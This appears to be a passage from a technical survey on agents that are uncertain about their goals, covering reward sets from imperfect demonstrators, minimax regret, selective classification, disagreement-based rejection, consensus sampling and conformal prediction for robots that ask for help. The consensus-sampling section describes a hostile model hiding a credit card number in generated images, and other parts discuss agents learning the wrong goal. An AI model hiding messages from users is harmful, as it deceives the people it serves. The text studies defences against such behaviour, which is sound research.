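More recent methods keep a set of rewards instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) learns the set from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit $\epsilon$ on how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour. Each demonstrator rules out the rewards under which their shortfall would exceed their limit. The remaining rewards are the candidates, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

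Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends a share $\alpha$ of their time on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before, and their limit is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, with 10 visited pairs and $\alpha = 0.2$, the limit must be below 0.02 when rewards are scaled to sum to 1. Under suitable conditions, the set can come close to the rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. However, if a declared limit is too strict, the set may exclude the true reward, and the agent could then find agreement among candidates that are all wrong.

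Once an agent has the set of possible rewards, it still needs a way to choose actions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, argue that worst-case methods need an artificial bound on the rewards. Without one, the possible loss is infinite for every policy, and the choice of bound introduces its own bias. They prefer to average the rewards, which means planning with a single reward at the centre of the set. For a demonstrator who always takes the best action, that reward is 1 for the demonstrator's own action in each state they visited and 0 for any other action there. Their algorithm gives every action in an unvisited state the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. With five actions, any action in an unvisited lava cell would get 0.2, more than a wrong action in a visited state, even though the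 rewards in the set disagree about lava.

### Minimax regret

A less pessimistic alternative to the worst-case rule uses *regret*, the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy could have earned under the same reward. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines the minimax-regret policy for a finite set of environments, which may have different rewards, as the policy whose largest regret across those environments is smallest.

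*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares the worst-case rule and the regret rule in training a small language model. The language model learned from a reward model that imperfectly predicts which answers people prefer, and the researchers considered all rewards within some distance of the reward model's scores. Suppose the reward model scores three answers 3, 2 and 0, and the true scores may differ from these by a total of 2. The worst-case rule gives the first two answers equal probability, because it penalises concentrating probability on any answer, however good. The regret rule gives them 75% and 25%.

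The regret rule raised the language model's score from a separate reward model, used only for evaluation, by 1.43 points at its peak. Ordinary training raised it by 1.20 or 1.27, depending on the algorithm, and the worst-case rule by 0.79.

These candidates were all small variations on one reward, so they shared a scale. With different goals, minimax regret needs a common scale just as maximin does, and it can select an action that scores very badly under one interpretation. In the office example, free lunches yield 6 fewer points of reported happiness than bonuses for cheerful answers, and the bonuses yield 6 fewer points of felt happiness than quieter ventilation. The two actions tie for the smallest maximum regret. If the bonuses raised reported happiness by 11 instead of 10, minimax regret would select the bonuses.

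Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret for a different purpose. Their adversary chooses the *level*, and a single true goal $R$ determines the regret:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \Big[\max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ is the level and $V^R$ is the expected reward. If an agent has learned to go to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese, the adversary can increase its regret by moving the cheese. The researchers prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward on any mix of the levels. Simply maximising the lowest reward doesn't give this protection, because some levels offer little reward to any policy, and an adversary could choose those whatever goal the agent has learned.

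In practice, the adversary has to find the levels that separate the goals and estimate the regret on them. When it could create such levels by editing others, training could prevent the failure even if the original levels contained none. The version that failed in the most complex game treated the agent's highest score so far as the best possible. The agent rarely scored well on the separating levels by chance, so this regret estimate was often too low. When a solver supplied exact values, the most flexible adversary protected the agent at every nonzero share of separating levels tested. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) works on better estimates.

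If the true goal is uncertain too, the adversary could choose both the level and the candidate reward. Training would then remove the regret caused by learning the wrong behaviour, but not the regret caused by a real conflict between the candidates. The delivery robot had no such conflict before the one-way system changed. Afterwards, its minimax-regret policy takes the bridge 81% of the time, with a regret of about 0.49 under either candidate. This remaining regret could indicate that the robot has left the agreement region, but the robot would need a separate rule to make it stop.

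## Abstaining where the candidates disagree

Learning theorists have a rule for when a learner should abstain, at least on questions with definite answers, such as whether the staff would find a ventilation setting too loud. The builders choose a class of hypotheses, each of which answers the question for every possible input. The hypotheses that match all the labelled examples form the *version space*. The learner answers for a new input only if every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer, and otherwise abstains.

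This rule never gives a wrong answer if the labels contain no errors and the true function is in the class. The true function then matches every example, so it is in the version space and any unanimous answer is correct. The remaining question is how often the learner has to abstain.

### A threshold and a feature that never varied

Suppose the staff object to the ventilation when it is louder than some unknown volume, on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone has tested $n$ volumes chosen uniformly at random. Any threshold between the loudest volume the staff accepted and the quietest one they rejected fits the results, so the learner abstains in that gap. The nearest test on each side of the true threshold is about $1/(n+1)$ away on average, unless the threshold is close to an end of the scale. The gap therefore averages about $2/(n+1)$, which is 2% of the scale with 99 tests.

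Suppose that all the tests used a low-pitched fan, and that the class includes hypotheses in which the acceptable volume depends on pitch. For a high-pitched fan, every threshold still fits the data, so the learner abstains at every volume. Another million tests at low pitch would nearly close the gap for low-pitched fans, but the learner would still know nothing about high-pitched ones. Extra CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end are useless for the same reason. A single test at high pitch would help more, because if the staff accept that fan at 0.6, they also accept it at any lower volume. If the builders had left pitch out of the class, the learner would answer confidently about high-pitched fans and might be wrong.

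### Perfect selective classification

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that no rule that guarantees zero errors can answer more questions than one that abstains exactly when consistent hypotheses disagree. If a rule answers a question on which two consistent hypotheses disagree, either hypothesis could be true, and the rule's answer would be wrong in one of those cases.

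They also calculated how much the learner can answer. Coverage here means the share of inputs on which it doesn't abstain. For a class of $|F|$ hypotheses and $m$ examples, coverage is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(|F|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

With ten hypotheses, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner answers at least 99% of questions. With 1,000 hypotheses, the guarantee falls to 30%, and it disappears above about 1,440. In ordinary learning, where the learner always answers and sometimes errs, the corresponding bound depends on the logarithm of $|F|$, which only triples when the number of hypotheses grows from ten to 1,000. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that the stronger dependence on $|F|$ is unavoidable for some classes.

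For infinite classes, coverage may be zero. In their example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and a straight line separates the arcs. However many examples the learner has, another line that fits them all can cut off a sliver of arc between two neighbouring examples, so the learner abstains on practically every new input. But if the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, coverage approaches 100% as examples accumulate.

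The learner can apply the rule without listing its hypotheses. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's method for linear classifiers, the learner adds the new input to the training data with one label, then with the other. If a linear boundary can separate the data both times, two hypotheses consistent with the training data disagree on the input, so the learner abstains.

### Learners that know what they know

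The coverage guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the examples. An agent's own actions affect what it sees next, so *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops that assumption and lets an adversary choose every input. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", and it then sees the correct answer if it said "I don't know". One wrong answer counts as failure, and the learner can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

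For a finite class with noise-free answers, the maximum number of abstentions is one less than the number of hypotheses, because the answer that follows each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis. In one of the paper's examples, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them whenever both are present. The learner predicts whether a given group will fight. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times. If it memorised the result for each group instead, it might have to abstain 1,024 times.

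The ban on mistakes can force a learner to abstain very often. Suppose an action is acceptable only if certain conditions hold, and the learner doesn't know which of $n$ conditions matter. A learner that guesses "unacceptable" whenever it is unsure makes at most $n+1$ mistakes. A learner that must never be wrong can need a number of abstentions that grows like $2^{n/2}$. With 40 conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second can need about a million abstentions.

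Noisy observations make the learner abstain more often. In Li and colleagues' framework, a learner abstains 738 times to learn the probability that a coin lands heads to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. If it could observe the probability directly, it would abstain once. The framework assumes that the true function is in the learner's hypothesis class, and Li and colleagues left open what to do when it isn't. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes this assumption.

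Li and colleagues designed the framework for agents that explore. In their route-finding example, the cost of each road is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights. An agent that has observed a cost of 3 for a road with features (1, 1, 1) and 1 for a road with features (1, 0, 0) can deduce that a road with features (0, 1, 1) has a cost of 2, even though it can't separate the second weight from the third. It can't deduce the cost of (0, 0, 1), so it provisionally assumes that the cost is zero, which encourages it to try that road. Under the agreement proposal, an agent detects what it doesn't know in the same way but avoids it, because learning by experience could mean driving into lava.

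### The disagreement coefficient

Even when every hypothesis in a version space is nearly correct, how often the learner abstains depends on where the hypotheses err. If they all err in the same places, the learner abstains only there, but if each errs in a different place, it may have to abstain almost everywhere.

The *disagreement coefficient*, due to Steve Hanneke, measures this. Let $B(f^*, r)$ be the set of hypotheses that differ from the true function $f^*$ on at most a share $r$ of inputs, and let $\Delta B(f^*, r)$ be the share of inputs on which at least two members of that set disagree. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, define the coefficient as

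$$\theta(r_0) = \sup_{r > r_0} \frac{\Delta B(f^*, r)}{r},$$

or 1 if that is larger. In the ventilation example, the thresholds within $r$ of the true one disagree over a band of width $2r$, so the coefficient is 2.

*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) explains how the disagreement coefficient predicts abstentions. After $m$ noise-free examples, the surviving hypotheses differ from the truth on a share of inputs that shrinks roughly like $1/m$. Multiplying that share by the coefficient gives an upper limit on how often the learner abstains. For the ventilation threshold, multiplying a share of $1/(n+1)$ by the coefficient of 2 gives the average gap found earlier.

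The coefficient also shows why contrived goals are so harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely game levels, and for each level the class includes a goal that differs from the true one only on that level. Each of these goals is 99.9% correct, but together they differ from the true goal on all 1,000 levels, so the coefficient is 1,000. The learner then has to abstain on every level it hasn't already seen.

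Most classes fall between these extremes. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the centre of a sphere in $k$ dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over its surface, Wiener and colleagues give a value within a factor of four of $\pi\sqrt{k}$ or $1/r_0$, whichever is smaller. In 100 dimensions, $\pi\sqrt{k}$ is about 31.

If some labels are wrong, the true function may not fit every example, and a strict version space would exclude it. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) showed that a learner can still match the best hypothesis in its class wherever it answers. The method keeps every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest, so it could also keep a goal like overvaluing shields. But a learner that matches the best hypothesis also repeats its mistakes. Even in Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's improved version, the limit on abstentions includes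 a term that grows with the best hypothesis's error rate and that more data doesn't remove.

### Trading errors for coverage

Builders who can tolerate a few errors may get many more answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe the options with a *risk-coverage curve*, where risk is the error rate among the answered inputs. In the ventilation example with 99 tests, abstaining in the gap gives 98% coverage and no errors. A learner that places its threshold in the middle of the gap and always answers is wrong about 0.5% of the time. The learner that abstains in the gap does so four times for every error it avoids.

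Large neural networks rarely have a usable version space, so builders might instead train two networks and abstain where they differ. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds disagree on new inputs about as often as each one is wrong. Suppose each network is wrong on 10% of inputs and they disagree on 10%. With only two possible labels, they must both be wrong on 5%. Abstaining where they differ therefore gives 90% coverage and a risk of about 5.6%, which is well above zero. The match between disagreement and error depends on the networks' average predictions being well calibrated, meaning the probabilities match how often each label is correct. It held under some changes in image type, such as certain moves between photographs, paintings and cartoons, but not others.

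#### Rejectron

A better method is to search for a classifier that disagrees, as D-BAT does. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proposed Rejectron, an algorithm that does this for a batch of unlabelled test inputs from any source, including an adversary.

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Find another classifier in the same class that agrees with $h$ on the training examples and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
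3. If the two disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, reject the inputs where they differ and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ on whatever remains.

Step 2 needs only ordinary training. Rejectron labels each remaining test input with the opposite of $h$'s answer and includes enough copies of the training examples that a mistake on any one of them outweighs the whole test batch. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. When the search stops, $h$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, by the same worst-case argument that supports D-BAT.

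Under the strict rule, the learner abstains on any input where even one consistent hypothesis disagrees with the rest. Rejectron ignores a hypothesis that disagrees on only a few inputs, so a goal with an exception for one game level has no effect unless that level is common in the batch. The learner therefore has to accept a small share of errors.

The worst-case guarantee needs a lot of data. For a class with a VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a class is) of 10, 100,000 training examples, 100,000 test inputs and 95% confidence, Rejectron rejects at most about 10% of inputs from the training source and errs on at most about 20% of new inputs from the test source. With 10 million training examples and 10 million test inputs, the limits fall to 1.2% and 2.3%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes require this much data, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

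The learner may need to reject every test input if the test inputs have nothing in common with the training data, so no fixed limit on *test* rejections is possible. But if 70% of the test inputs come from the training source and 30% are entirely new, the rejection rate is at most 30 percentage points above the rate on training inputs. The guarantee also weakens if no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one is wrong 1% of the time on both sources, no method can guarantee that errors on the test source and rejections on the training source will both stay below about 3.5%.

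Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained on lower-case letters and used two test sets, each half ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set was capitals, and the rest of the second was thousands of barely altered copies of letters the classifier had misclassified. The simplified version trained a second classifier to tell test letters from training letters, then rejected those that looked most like test letters. With a suitable cut-off, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training which inputs to reject, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals but 76.8% on the set with copied letters, and it rejected 21% of ordinary letters.

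SelectiveNet fixes its rejection rule before receiving the test inputs, so an attacker who finds one input that it accepts and misclassifies can reuse that input indefinitely. However, the simplified version of the algorithm detects unfamiliar inputs, whether or not any candidates disagree about them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using unlabelled test data than for searching for disagreement.

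#### Detecting a shift in a whole batch

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) did test that search on realistic data in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. Their method, Detectron, uses the search to decide whether a whole batch of new inputs differs from the training data in a way that makes the classifier unreliable.

Detectron trains up to five new classifiers in turn. Each is trained to match the training labels and to disagree with the original classifier on the new inputs where no earlier one has disagreed. The two goals are weighted so that disagreeing on the entire batch counts for less than getting one more training example right. A flexible network can learn to disagree on almost any input if trained long enough, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the process on batches of ordinary data. Detectron raises an alarm only if the new batch produces more disagreement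 than 95% of the ordinary ones.

The table shows how often this test detected a real shift, compared with a test that measured disagreement in a plain ensemble. Both had a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Data | Plain ensemble, 10 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Plain ensemble, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected everyday images | 23% | 37% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 10% | 97% | 13% | 96% |
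| Heart patients from other health systems | 2% | 24% | 32% | 82% |

The plain ensemble's weakness was clearest on the tissue slides, where its members continued to agree on images from unfamiliar hospitals. The comparison for heart patients is harder to interpret because Detectron used decision trees there and the ensemble used neural networks. A second version of Detectron, which scores the uncertainty of the classifiers' averaged predictions, detected the shift in both the tissue slides and the heart patients every time with 50 inputs.

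On the image data, accuracy on the inputs that no classifier disputed rose as Detectron added classifiers. This suggests that builders could also use the disagreements to reject individual inputs. An agent that stops whenever the alarm sounds will stop for about one ordinary batch in 20. Each new batch also requires more training. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test may miss harmful shifts when the original classifier comes from an underspecified class, which is the situation that matters most for the agreement proposal.

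### Consensus sampling for generative models

Two language models will almost never write the same paragraph, even when either one would be fine, so a rule that requires identical outputs would nearly always abstain. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares the probabilities that the models give to an output. The method is meant to protect users from a model that hides things no inspection could detect, such as a secret message in an image.

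The method uses $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it picks a model at random, generates an output $y$, and asks every model how probable $y$ was. If $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(k)}(y)$ are those probabilities in increasing order, it returns $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)}.$$

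If it has returned nothing after $R$ rounds, it abstains.

If three models, two of them assumed safe, give an output probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, the method returns that output 90% of the time when it samples it. If one model gives it 0.03 and the other two give it 0.0001, the method returns it about 1% of the time. Setting $s$, the number of models assumed safe, to 1 is closest to a unanimity rule, because any model can then block an output by giving it zero probability. A larger $s$ prevents a single model from doing this.

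The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. In any one round, the chance of returning $y$ is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't be higher than the average over the $s$ safest models. Adding up $R$ rounds gives the limit. It holds for every definition of "unsafe", so the definition doesn't have to be specified. But the limit is low only if the $s$ safest models rarely produce unsafe outputs. If each would produce one a millionth of the time, the limit for ten rounds is one in 100,000.

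To limit abstentions as well as risk, Kalai and colleagues need most of the models to be safe and the safe ones to overlap. The overlap of a set of models $S$ is $\sum_y \min_{i \in S} p_i(y)$, where $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ produces output $y$. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no output in common. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. This limit is 35% after ten rounds and falls below 1% after 44, but using 44 rounds makes the limit on risk 44 times what it is with one round.

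A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts, two ordinary sources and a third source that hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would have returned a compromised image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile source gave its own images a probability of one. Each round still had only a 50% chance of returning an image. With 30 prompts, the true rate of compromised images could have been as high as 12%.

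Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, because small differences in style multiply with every word. The method would then abstain almost every time. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the final text from short hints supplied by larger ones. Models overlap much more easily when there are few possible outputs, and for a yes-or-no decision overlap amounts to ordinary agreement. Consensus sampling therefore suits an agent that chooses from a short list of actions better than one that writes long programs. The guarantee covers one response at a time, so the risk can build up over a series of decisions. It also gives little protection against prompts that make most of the models misbehave in the same way.

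## Conformal prediction sets as a test of ambiguity

An agent built on one language model may have no separate candidate interpretations to compare, but it has the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer, though these may be badly wrong. *Conformal prediction* uses labelled examples to turn these probabilities into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The agent can act if the set has one member and treat the situation as ambiguous if it has several.

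### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose a household robot receives an instruction such as "put the bowl in the microwave", and a language model assigns a probability to each action the robot might take. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Collect $n$ examples that played no part in training the model, each labelled with the correct action.
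2. Give each example a score that is higher the less the model expected the correct label. A common choice is 1 minus the probability of that label.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and let $\hat q$ be the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the builders accept.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rank is $\lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$. If the 90th score is 0.7, the set contains every action with a probability of at least 0.3. When the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.40, the set contains both and the robot asks. If the probabilities are instead 0.90 and 0.08, the set contains only the plastic bowl and the robot acts.

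If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the examples' scores (ignoring ties). The prediction set contains the correct label exactly when that score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90%. This probability is called "coverage" in conformal prediction, but in selective prediction the word means the share of inputs the system answers.

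*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the result holds for any model and any score. It requires only that the examples and the new input be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. A poor model has the same coverage as a good one but produces larger sets.

The 90% coverage is also an average over the sets of calibration examples the builders might have drawn. With 99 examples per set, true coverage varies by about three percentage points from one set to another, and about one set in a hundred gives coverage below 82%.

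An accurate model can produce a cut-off so strict that no prediction set can contain two labels. If $\hat q$ is below 0.5, a label needs more than half the probability to qualify, so an even split between two actions leaves the set empty. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), Wang, Xie and colleagues reached a cut-off of 87% on mathematics questions. Their system sends empty sets to a person for full review, and an agent that uses prediction sets to decide whether it may act needs a similar rule.

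### Planners that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which applies this test to robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes four possible next steps, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. If only one option passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among the options that passed.

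In a task with several steps, the robot's earlier actions affect the situations it meets later, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole tasks, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step. A single cut-off then covers the entire plan. To be 99% confident of meeting the target with the particular 400 labelled examples they had drawn, they loosened the cut-off slightly, which lets more options into the sets. For a target of 85%, this means aiming for about 89%.

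In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls following instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the position. KnowNo came closer to its 85% target than the alternatives, which included asking the model directly whether it was certain. Ren and colleagues then tested KnowNo on two physical robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and the other fetched and threw away objects in an office kitchen.

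| | Sorting food | Office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 76% |
| Trials in which the robot asked | 92% | 67% |
| Correct plans if it never asked | 41% | 62% |

The success target applies to the robot and the person together, and the guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly. The food-sorting robot met its planning target by asking for help in nearly every trial. When correct plans failed in the kitchen, they failed during physical execution, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

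Newer planners use the same rule but try to ask less often. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained a small language model to plan in a grid world. Before training, the model assigned high confidence to wrong actions, so calibration put all six actions in every set and the planner asked at every step. With a 95% coverage target, ordinary training reduced questions to 12.7% of steps. Adding a penalty for sets that contained a rival alongside the correct action reduced them to 9.7%, and the share of missions completed without questions rose from 41% to 50%. Coverage stayed at 98.7%. It was also above target in a test of 80 missions with unfamiliar objects, where the guarantee no longer applied.

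A penalty like this could be harmful for an agent with an ambiguous goal. If the training examples always resolve an ambiguous instruction the same way, the penalty teaches the model to drop the other reading, and the robot stops asking about it.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied conformal sets to three language models that debated exam questions and then pooled their probabilities. On 586 of 4,158 questions, the debate ended with all three models giving the same wrong answer. At a 95% coverage target, the set contained more than one answer in 82% of those cases, but also in 32% of the cases where the models agreed on the right answer. Flagging every question whose top answer had a pooled probability below 95% caught 79% of the wrong agreements and 27% of the right ones. Conformal prediction detected errors about as well as this fixed threshold, but it also provided a coverage guarantee and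 a shortlist for the person who takes over. In law, however, the system settled only 6% of questions by itself.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Suppose 10% of a household robot's instructions are ambiguous. If its prediction sets contain the correct action for every clear instruction and miss it for every ambiguous one, coverage is exactly 90%. Builders would prefer a guarantee for each situation. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that no method can provide one in general without assumptions about the data, unless its sets are too large to be useful. Builders can calibrate separately for a few known groups, such as instructions that mention one object and those that mention several, but this requires labelled examples from every group and gives no separate guarantee for kinds of conflict that nobody foresaw.

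The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to one-member sets on their own either. Suppose the robot gets a one-member set in 50 cases out of 100, acts on it without asking, and is right 40 times, while the other 50 sets all contain the correct action. Coverage is 90%, but a fifth of the actions the robot takes without asking are wrong.

The sets also cover the label, which may not reveal the intended goal. If builders calibrate a CoinRun agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, "move right" is the correct label whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level. An agent that has learned to go right will get one-member sets and high coverage. If somebody then moves the coin, the new levels are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds, but the agent still gets one-member sets. Including some displaced coins in the calibration data may not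 be enough. If they make up 5% of levels, the agent can be wrong on all of them and still meet a 90% coverage target.

### Scoring with several candidates

The classifier that learned to tell cows from camels by their backgrounds has the same problem. It might give "camel" a probability of 99% for a picture of a cow in a desert. Conformal prediction only compares that probability with a cut-off, so the prediction set is {camel}, even though the interpretation based on the animal would give "cow".

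Now suppose the builders have one head for animals and one for backgrounds, and score each label by the *highest* probability that any head gives it:

$$s(x,y) = 1 - \max_i p_i(y \mid x).$$

If the cut-off is 0.8, the cow in the desert gets the set {cow, camel}, because each label gets a probability of 0.99 from one of the heads. Averaging the heads would give each label 0.5 and leave the set empty, which would also stop the agent. But with nine background heads and one animal head, the average for "camel" is about 0.89, so averaging returns {camel}, while taking the maximum still keeps both labels. The guarantee holds for either score on data like the calibration examples, but in the desert the agent relies on the animal head for protection.

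Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, have a language model list the rival interpretations. In their example, a person tells a robot arm to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all the action plans the robot has generated use the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model strongly favours those plans and ignores the possibility that the person is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues instead ask it for possible intents $\theta$ behind the instruction $L$, and then for the best option $y$ under each intent:

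$$P(y \mid L) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid L).$$

The options include "none of the above", which is correct if the person is left-handed. If several options pass the cut-off, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to guide the arm and learns from the correction.

Yuan and colleagues also require the set to contain every acceptable action, whereas KnowNo requires at least one. This discourages the robot from guessing a preference the person hasn't stated. In tests with 80 calibration examples and a target of 85%, scoring by intent gave the best balance between reaching the target and asking few questions. However, the sum is still an average. If the model's estimate is that 10% of people are left-handed, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 0.1, and any cut-off above that removes it.

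In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues build the smallest set of labels to which every member of an ensemble assigns at least the target probability. For each individual input, the set contains the true label with at least that probability if the true label probabilities are a weighted average of the members' predictions. On three real datasets, ensembles without further calibration met a 90% target on only 52%, 61% and 33% of inputs. Calibrating on examples that many people had labelled raised these shares to at least 90% on all three datasets, but made the sets larger.

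Their method keeps prediction sets small by including some labels at random, which makes the sets unsuitable as permission to act. For the cow in the desert, it would include each label independently 90% of the time, so 18% of the sets would contain only one label even though the heads disagree completely. An agent should include both labels every time.

It may also be possible to detect rivals without training separate heads. A probability of 50% can mean that the labels are noisy or that the model lacks information. In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) separate the two by adding the new input to the data with a trial label and retraining. They prove that if an ideal Bayesian learner's average probability for that label is $w$ before retraining and rises by $\Phi$ afterwards, the variance of the probability across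 plausible models is $w\Phi$.

If two equally plausible models give "cow" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their average is 0.5, and updating on a single trial label of "cow" raises it to 0.98. If both models give 0.5, the average stays at 0.5. This check is a graded version of El-Yaniv and Wiener's test, in which a learner abstains if it can fit a new input with either label. The check detects only rivals to which the learner still assigns non-negligible probability, and it requires approximations for large neural networks.

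### Repairs for shifting data

An agent that meets new situations will often break exchangeability, and statisticians have developed two main repairs. The first, from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. The weight is the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of } x \text{ in use}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ in calibration}}.$$

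If 10% of the calibration instructions are ambiguous but half of those in use are, weighting corrects for this by giving each ambiguous example a weight of 5 and each clear one about 0.56. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting reduces the effective sample size and makes coverage more variable. By a common rule of thumb, 100 examples with these weights have an effective sample size of about 36.

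The builders must know the ratio or estimate it, which they can do from unlabelled inputs. They must also assume that the correct label for a given input stays the same. Every kind of input the agent will meet must have had some chance of appearing in calibration, a condition that *JAWS* (2022) states formally. For example, if every calibration photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, a cow in a desert fails this condition because the ratio would require dividing by zero. Weighting also doesn't help when the inputs stay the same but the model's behaviour changes. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that coverage calibrated on language models answering alone fell from 90% to 74% when the models saw peers agree on a wrong answer.

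Weighting normally assumes that the new distribution is fixed in advance, whereas an agent's actions help determine what it sees next. The second repair drops this assumption and corrects the cut-off as errors occur. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), the working error rate $\alpha_t$ changes after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

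where $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one set in ten misses, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% even if the data keep changing.

The correction comes only after the mistakes. With 99 calibration examples and these settings, it can take eleven misses in a row before the set includes every label, and each miss may be an action that the agent can't undo. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that most existing methods adapt slowly and proposes a faster one.

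The adaptive method also needs the correct label after every prediction. A robot like KnowNo's gets a label only when it asks for help, which it does when its set has several members. Those sets usually contain the correct action. If the robot updates only on these cases, 100 sets in a row that contain the correct action raise the working error rate from 0.1 to 0.2, so it aims for 80% coverage instead of 90%. Its sets shrink and it asks less often, while its mistakes with one-member sets never enter the calculation. Builders could avoid this bias by having someone check a random sample of all the robot's decisions, including the confident ones, and updating only on that sample.

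## Detecting disagreement over goals written in ordinary language

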